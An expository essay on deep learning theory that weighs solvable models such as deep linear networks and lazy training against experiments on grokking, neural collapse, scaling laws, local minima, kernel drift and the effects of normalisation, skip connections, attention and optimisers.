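The theorems about linear units, random gates and random features do not cover networks trained in the ordinary way, so only experiments can show which predictions carry over. In a 2025 position paper, Nam and colleagues collect cases that favour the idealised models and argue that layered structure explains much of what networks do, even without activation functions. Other researchers tested theoretical claims on standard image classifiers, and several of the claims failed. How much the favourable cases show depends partly on how much of the answer the researchers built into the model by hand.

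### Skills that appear one after another

The most detailed favourable test uses an artificial task called multitask sparse parity. Each input has five control bits, one of which is 1, and 32 skill bits. The control bit that is 1 selects one of five skills, each of which depends on its own three skill bits. The network should output $S$ if an even number of those three bits are 1, and $-S$ otherwise. Skill $k$ occurs with frequency $p_k$ proportional to $k^{-1.6}$, so the first skill makes up 59% of the data and the fifth 4.5%.

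Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, trained a two-layer ReLU network of width 1,000 on this task and compared it with the model

$$f=\sum_k a_kb_k\,g_k,$$

where $g_k$ is the correct parity function for skill $k$ and equals 0 when the control bits select another skill. The skills can't interfere with each other in this model, because only one $g_k$ is nonzero on any input. Each product $a_kb_k$ therefore follows the logistic curve of a deep linear network, at a speed proportional to $p_k$.

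The real network learned much more slowly than this model, so the researchers added a constant that slows every skill by the same factor. Fitting it to a network trained on a single skill gave a factor of 22. With no further fitting, the model predicted the learning curves of all five skills in the larger problem. They report an equivalent result for a transformer, the architecture behind large language models.

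This test relies heavily on features supplied by hand. The model starts with all five parity functions and only has to scale them, whereas the network has to find the right three bits for each skill among 4,960 possible triples. The factor of 22 represents that entire search, and the theory doesn't predict its value.

The timing is also weaker evidence for layered structure than it looks. If all skills start equally weak, the layered model predicts learning times in the ratio 1 : 3.0 : 5.8 : 9.2 : 13.1, but a one-layer model with the same parity functions predicts the same ratios, because they depend only on the frequencies. The product $a_kb_k$ gives each curve its shape, a long delay followed by a sudden rise. Surprisingly, the skills hardly interfere in the real network, although they share its hidden units. Nam and colleagues suggest that this is because the network finishes learning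 frequent skills before it starts making progress on rarer ones.

The built-in functions matter even more when data are scarce. The original model learns a skill from a single example, which no real network could do. Nam and colleagues therefore split each parity function into $D_c$ separate pieces, so that the model needs $D_c$ examples to learn a skill. They again calibrated the model on the first skill only.

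The same model gives scaling laws, which relate the loss to the training time or the size of the network. Suppose there are very many skills, and the $k$-th most common has frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. After time $T$ the model has learned roughly the first $K=T^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ of them. The remaining loss is proportional to the total frequency of the rest, which scales as $K^{-\alpha}$, so the loss falls as $T^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. At $\alpha=0.6$, training ten times longer divides the loss by 2.4. The power law in the loss comes from the power law assumed in the data. Simon and colleagues write that no framework can yet reliably predict the exponents for realistic data.

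### The collapse of last-layer features

Neural collapse combines a drop in rank with a specific arrangement of features and output weights. In a classifier trained until it fits its data, the last hidden features of all training examples in a class converge to a single vector. Once the overall average is subtracted, the class vectors have equal lengths and equal angles between them, with a cosine of $-\tfrac19$ for ten classes. Each class's output weights also line up with its vector, and the network in effect chooses the class with the nearest vector. Nam and colleagues cite ResNet18, trained on CIFAR-10, as an example.

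The usual explanation treats the last hidden features of every training example as free parameters. Put these features in the columns of a matrix $H$, and let $W$ be the output weights. For $n$ examples in $c$ classes of equal size, the targets $Y$ have a single 1 in each column. Training $WH$ to match $Y$ is then the problem of a deep linear network with $L=2$. If the two matrices start very small, they stay nearly balanced, with $W^\top W=HH^\top$. An exact fit, $WH=Y$, then forces

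$$H=\sqrt{c/n}\;W^\top Y,\qquad WW^\top=\sqrt{n/c}\;I .$$

The first equation means that examples of the same class have identical features, parallel to the output weights for that class. The second means that the features of different classes are perpendicular. Subtracting the average of $c$ perpendicular vectors of equal length from each of them gives vectors with pairwise cosines of $-1/(c-1)$, as observed.

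Here the researchers assume that the lower layers can give each training example any features at all. An actual linear network couldn't fit the CIFAR-10 labels exactly, because there are 50,000 training images but only 3,072 input values per image. The argument gives a good reason for the final geometry on the training set, but it doesn't explain how the lower layers come to produce those features, or what features they give to new images. Nam and colleagues describe their derivation as non-rigorous and expect the low-rank bias to hold approximately with nonlinear units.

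### Removing delayed generalisation

Sometimes a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on new data only much later, a delay known as grokking. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that the network first fits the data lazily, with its initial features, and learns better features afterwards. Their main example is a nonlinear network with $N$ hidden units and $D$ inputs,

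$$f(x)=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\phi(w_i\cdot x),\qquad \phi(h)=h+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}h^2,$$

which has to learn the target $\tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2$. Only the hidden weights train. A large output multiplier $\alpha$ makes training start out lazy.

Like a random features model, a lazy network needs on the order of $D^2$ examples to generalise on this target, but a network that turns its weights towards $\beta$ needs only on the order of $D$. If the number of examples is between these two, the network can fit the training set before it starts to generalise. In the experiments, raising the multiplier $\alpha$ lengthened this delay and lowering it removed the delay. Changing $\alpha$ also eliminated grokking in a two-layer network on MNIST and in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition.

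These experiments are stronger evidence than a match between two curves because they change the proposed cause and observe the effect. They also count against explanations that rely on shrinking weights. In the polynomial example, Kumar and colleagues used plain gradient descent without weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights during training), and the overall size of the weights grew as the network generalised.

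This experiment supplies less by hand than the parity test does. The activation function contains a squared term, as the target does, so the network can represent the target exactly, but it has to learn the direction $\beta$. But because the network is nonlinear, the experiment tests the distinction between lazy and rich training rather than the claim that linear units are enough.

Nam and colleagues do offer a linear version, much like the one-input network that illustrated lazy training earlier. With $p$ hidden units its output is $\tfrac{x}{Z}\sum_ia_ib_i$, where every weight starts at 1 or $-1$ and the target is $Sx$. Suppose half the units initially push the output in the right direction and half in the wrong one, and let $\Sigma_0=p/Z$. Training multiplies the weights of the helpful units by $\sqrt\gamma$ and divides the others by the same amount, where

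$$\gamma=\frac{S+\sqrt{\Sigma_0^2+S^2}}{\Sigma_0}.$$

The ratio of the initial size $\Sigma_0$ to the target size $S$ determines whether training is lazy. The weights change by only 5% when the ratio is 10, but the helpful weights grow 4.5-fold when it is 0.1. However, this network can't grok, because with a single input any weights that fit one nonzero example fit all the others.

They then tested the ratio on a nonlinear model, a four-layer tanh network trained on 1,000 MNIST images. To produce a delay, they made the initial weights five times larger than a standard rule prescribes. Enlarging the targets, or shrinking the inputs, the outputs or the initial weights, then shortened or removed the delay. Changes in scale can therefore cause or remove grokking, though the test doesn't establish that scale causes every case.

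Other work on grokking is consistent with weight decay playing a role. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formally describes the fast lazy phase and the slow rich phase, and notes that the transition between them tends to come much later and be less sharp without weight decay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between weight size and delayed generalisation as still unclear.

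The linear theory is less reliable about which layer should start larger. It identified the imbalance between layers as worth adjusting, but nonlinear networks were needed to find which way to adjust it. In a linear network with equally many inputs and outputs, a large imbalance makes training lazy whichever layer is larger. Activation functions break this symmetry. Training only the output layer of a ReLU network is always lazy, whereas training only the first layer can change the features. Nam and colleagues cite an experiment in which a one-layer transformer generalised much sooner when researchers shrank its initial token embeddings, which make up less than 6% of its parameters.

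### Four predictions that fared worse

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019), in *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, tested common theoretical beliefs about local minima, small weights, constant kernels and low rank.

They first extended the counterexamples of Yun and colleagues to ReLU networks of any depth, with any number of outputs and any continuous loss. Each local minimum of a linear classifier, subject to a rank limit set by the narrowest layer, gives the deep network a local minimum with the same outputs on the training data. The construction again uses biases large enough to keep every gate open. They then trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 from several starting points:

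| Starting weights | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.006 |
| Copy of a trained linear classifier | 1.570 |
| Biases raised by 20 | 2.330 |
| Biases random between −50 and 50 | 2.315 |
| Biases random between −10 and 10, no momentum | 0.220 |

A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.303, so two of these networks ended up slightly worse than uninformed guessing. The results show that training can stop at points much worse than the best. This is consistent with standard training working in practice, because the bad starts were deliberate. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that engineers have tuned initialisation and optimisers over the years until networks avoid such minima.

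Training was effectively stuck at the end of each run, but it is less certain that each run reached a true minimum. The copy of the linear classifier finished with a gradient of length 0.04, compared with 0.007 for the standard network. The copy's largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 114,000 and its smallest was estimated at 0.016, which is so small that an iterative method can hardly distinguish it from a slightly negative value.

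One test of whether small weights generalise better replaced weight decay with a penalty that pulls the total squared size of the weights towards a chosen value, slightly above the one weight decay produces. On CIFAR-10 with normalised inputs, ResNet-18 reached a test accuracy of 94.99% with this penalty and 94.76% with weight decay, averaged over ten runs. But ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, which makes the size of most weights irrelevant to the output. A ResNet without batch normalisation is a cleaner test, and its accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points, less than twice the standard error of the gain. Smaller weights evidently aren't always better, though the differences are slight.

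A more damaging test, of whether the neural tangent kernel stays constant, compared the kernel on 25 random CIFAR-10 images before and after training, for networks of increasing width. In a simple convolutional network, the two kernels became more alike as width increased, apart from a change of overall scale, and fully connected networks followed the same trend over most widths. In Wide ResNets, which perform much better, the kernels became less alike. This happened only when the networks had both batch normalisation and skip connections. With either one removed, the correlation between the kernels hardly depended on width. These results don't refute the theorems about infinitely wide networks, which assume particular scalings of the weights and the learning rate, but they do mean that making a standard ResNet wider need not bring it closer to lazy training.

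For rank, they fine-tuned trained ResNet-18 models in ways that either lowered or raised the rank of the weight matrices:

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Unmodified | Rank lowered | Rank raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy, ordinary training | 94.66% | 94.44% | 93.66% |
| Test accuracy, adversarial training | 79.37% | 78.34% | 80.00% |
| Accuracy under attack, adversarial training | 35.38% | 33.68% | 35.55% |

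Adversarial training uses images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause mistakes. Raising the rank helped a little in adversarial training but hurt in ordinary training, so low rank doesn't seem to be what makes these networks generalise. Training still reduced the effective rank of the matrices from its initial value, which agrees with the bias found in deep linear networks. The experiment is evidence only against the further assumption that this bias is useful.

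### What a ReLU does to the balance between layers

In a linear network, $W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}$ and $W_kW_k^\top$ change at the same rate. Basu, Mukherjee and Vasudevan (2019), in *Layer Dynamics of Linearised Neural Nets*, asked whether this identity still holds with ReLU units. For a single training example it does, as long as no gate opens or closes and we delete the units whose gates are closed. But different examples close different gates, and the identity fails when their gradients are added. They conclude that neighbouring layers need not grow equally in a ReLU network.

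This conclusion goes too far for the networks they analyse, which have no biases. Doubling all the weights in any one layer doubles the output. The sum over a layer of each weight times its gradient is therefore the same for every layer. Under gradient flow, this total determines how fast the sum of a layer's squared weights changes, so the sums of squared weights still grow equally.

The relationship between different units is what breaks. Take two hidden units with input weights $w_1,w_2$, output weights $v_1,v_2$ and gates $g_1,g_2$, and let $e_n$ be the target minus the output on example $n$. Then

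$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(v_1v_2-w_1\cdot w_2\right)=\sum_ne_n\left(g_1^{(n)}-g_2^{(n)}\right)\left(v_2\,w_1\cdot x_n-v_1\,w_2\cdot x_n\right).$$

The right-hand side is zero if the two gates match on every example, as they always do in a linear network. With a ReLU, any example that opens one gate and closes the other can contribute. The low-rank argument for linear networks, including the explanation of neural collapse above, needs the whole matrix identity, not just equal growth in the size of the layers.

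Basu and colleagues also trained one deep ReLU network on MNIST, with 100 units per hidden layer. The norms of its layers grew at different rates early on, but those of the top three layers later grew at similar rates. Basu and colleagues conjecture that the upper layers of ReLU networks tend to do this. We can't tell from the plot whether balance fails, because it shows each layer's norm instead of its squared norm. Even if the squared norms grow at the same rate, a layer of norm 5 gains norm twice as fast as a layer of norm 10.

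### The dispute over method

Nam and colleagues want researchers to explore linear models fully before turning to activation functions. If a linear network shows some phenomenon, activation functions aren't necessary for it, and researchers can stop looking for an explanation in the details of the task. Their example is grokking, which its discoverers first saw on small arithmetic datasets and which many linked to the peculiarities of such data. Nam and colleagues concede that linear networks lose expressive power and that some phenomena may need nonlinear units. Goldblum and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from their own experiments and call on theorists "to move past the study of toy models", naming deep linear networks in particular.

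A plateau in a linear network proves that plateaus can arise without activation functions, but a real network may have a plateau for some other reason. Identifying the cause in the real network takes an intervention, as when Kumar and colleagues changed the output scale and the delay disappeared.

In an April 2026 paper, Simon and colleagues treat solvable models as one of five parts of a future theory. The others are limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, theories of training settings such as the learning rate, and behaviour that many different networks share. They compare solvable models to the harmonic oscillator, which physicists don't treat as a complete description of matter. They also want researchers to state openly where the theory breaks down.

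A deep linear network is linear in its inputs but not in its weights, while a lazy network is linear in its weights but not in its inputs. Solvable models with both kinds of nonlinearity exist for special cases, such as two-layer networks with quadratic activation functions, but there is no general framework.

### What standard training adds

Critics say these models leave out too much of standard training to explain it. This criticism is fairer for some omissions than for others.

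The clearest limitation of linear models is their expressive power. In experiments by Goldblum and colleagues, a linear classifier, which can compute any function that a deep linear network can, reached 40.5% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 59% for a four-layer ReLU network and 95% for ResNet-18. Random features and lazy models can represent nonlinear functions, but they don't adapt their features. Deep linear networks learn only linear features. The mean-field theory of wide networks covers feature learning with nonlinear activation functions, but it requires a lot of computation.

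Most solvable models leave out normalisation. Oyedotun, Papadopoulos and Aouada (2022), in *A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks*, list several theoretical papers that assume away both activation functions and batch normalisation, and defend the practice because the results have proved useful. But normalisation changes the mechanism behind the linear results. If a normalising step follows a layer, doubling that layer's weights leaves the output unchanged and halves their gradient. Under gradient flow, the sum of the layer's squared weights then stays constant. A deep linear network leaves its plateaus because growth in one layer speeds up learning in its neighbours, and the normalised layer can't grow. Calculations with random weights cover batch normalisation, but only at the start of training.

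Adding skip connections to a linear model can greatly shorten the usual plateau. In the scalar case, a skip connection changes a layer's factor from $w$ to $1+w$, so a network with very small weights starts with a product close to 1 instead of 0. With $L=3$ and a target of 3, gradient flow then reaches half the target at time 0.07. Without skip connections, it takes until time 3.14, starting from a product of 0.001. Predictions of long plateaus therefore need checking before they are applied to residual networks. The scalar calculation also omits the interaction with batch normalisation that reversed the kernel trend in Wide ResNets.

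Theorists use linear attention as a simplified model of attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each token (a word or piece of a word) draws on the others. Ordinary attention computes a score for each pair of tokens and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, while linear attention uses the raw scores. Nam and colleagues include linear attention among the applications of their approach, citing a 2023 paper by Ahn and colleagues whose title suggests that it is "(maybe) all you need" to understand how transformers train.

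If each token is a single number, the connection with deep linear networks is exact. Let $q$, $k$ and $v$ be the query, key and value weights. The output for token $x$ is

$$\sum_j(qx)(kx_j)(vx_j)=qkv\;x\sum_jx_j^2 .$$

This expression is nonlinear in the tokens, but it depends on the weights only through their product $qkv$. If the target is a multiple of the same expression and the three weights start equal, the product follows the equation for a linear network with $L=3$, apart from a constant factor in time. The model can therefore produce plateaus.

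Without softmax, raising one token's score no longer reduces the attention given to the others. With scores of 2 and 1, softmax gives shares of 73% and 27%. Doubling both scores changes the shares to 88% and 12%, so a transformer can learn to concentrate attention on one token by enlarging its weights. In linear attention, the ratio stays 2 to 1 when both scores double. Simon and colleagues cite several solvable models of attention that keep some nonlinearity, but they still list self-attention among the components that a general solvable model should explain.

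Most of the exact solutions assume infinitely small steps, although simple models can handle finite ones. For the loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$, the curvature at a minimum is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, and gradient descent can settle there only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the curvature. From $w_1=3$, $w_2=0$, gradient flow ends at a minimum with a curvature of 9.2. With a learning rate of 0.5, that minimum is unstable, and gradient descent can settle only where the curvature is at most 4, so the two weights are closer in size. This fits a more general result reported by Simon and colleagues, that full-batch gradient descent behaves like gradient flow with a penalty on curvature. Such a description exists only in special cases for training on small random batches.

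Vastola (2026), in *On the Stability of Learning*, tested a related stability threshold in a nonlinear network. Each weight receives its gradient only at random times, in steps enlarged so that they are correct on average. For a single weight with curvature $s$, the variance stays finite only if gradients arrive at a rate above $s/2$. Vastola calculated the corresponding threshold for a two-layer network that learns to match a teacher network, starting close to the teacher's weights. At 0.98 times the threshold the loss diverged, as predicted. Training still looked unstable at 1.2 and 1.3 times the threshold, and became smooth only at twice the threshold. Any smooth loss is nearly quadratic close to a minimum, so the test provides little evidence about networks that start far from one.

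The models are least informative about adaptive optimisers. Muon has been solved exactly in linear networks, where it reverses the order of learning found under gradient descent. No comparable account exists for Adam in realistic networks, and Simon and colleagues call it fundamentally unclear why Adam and Muon consistently train language models better than stochastic gradient descent.
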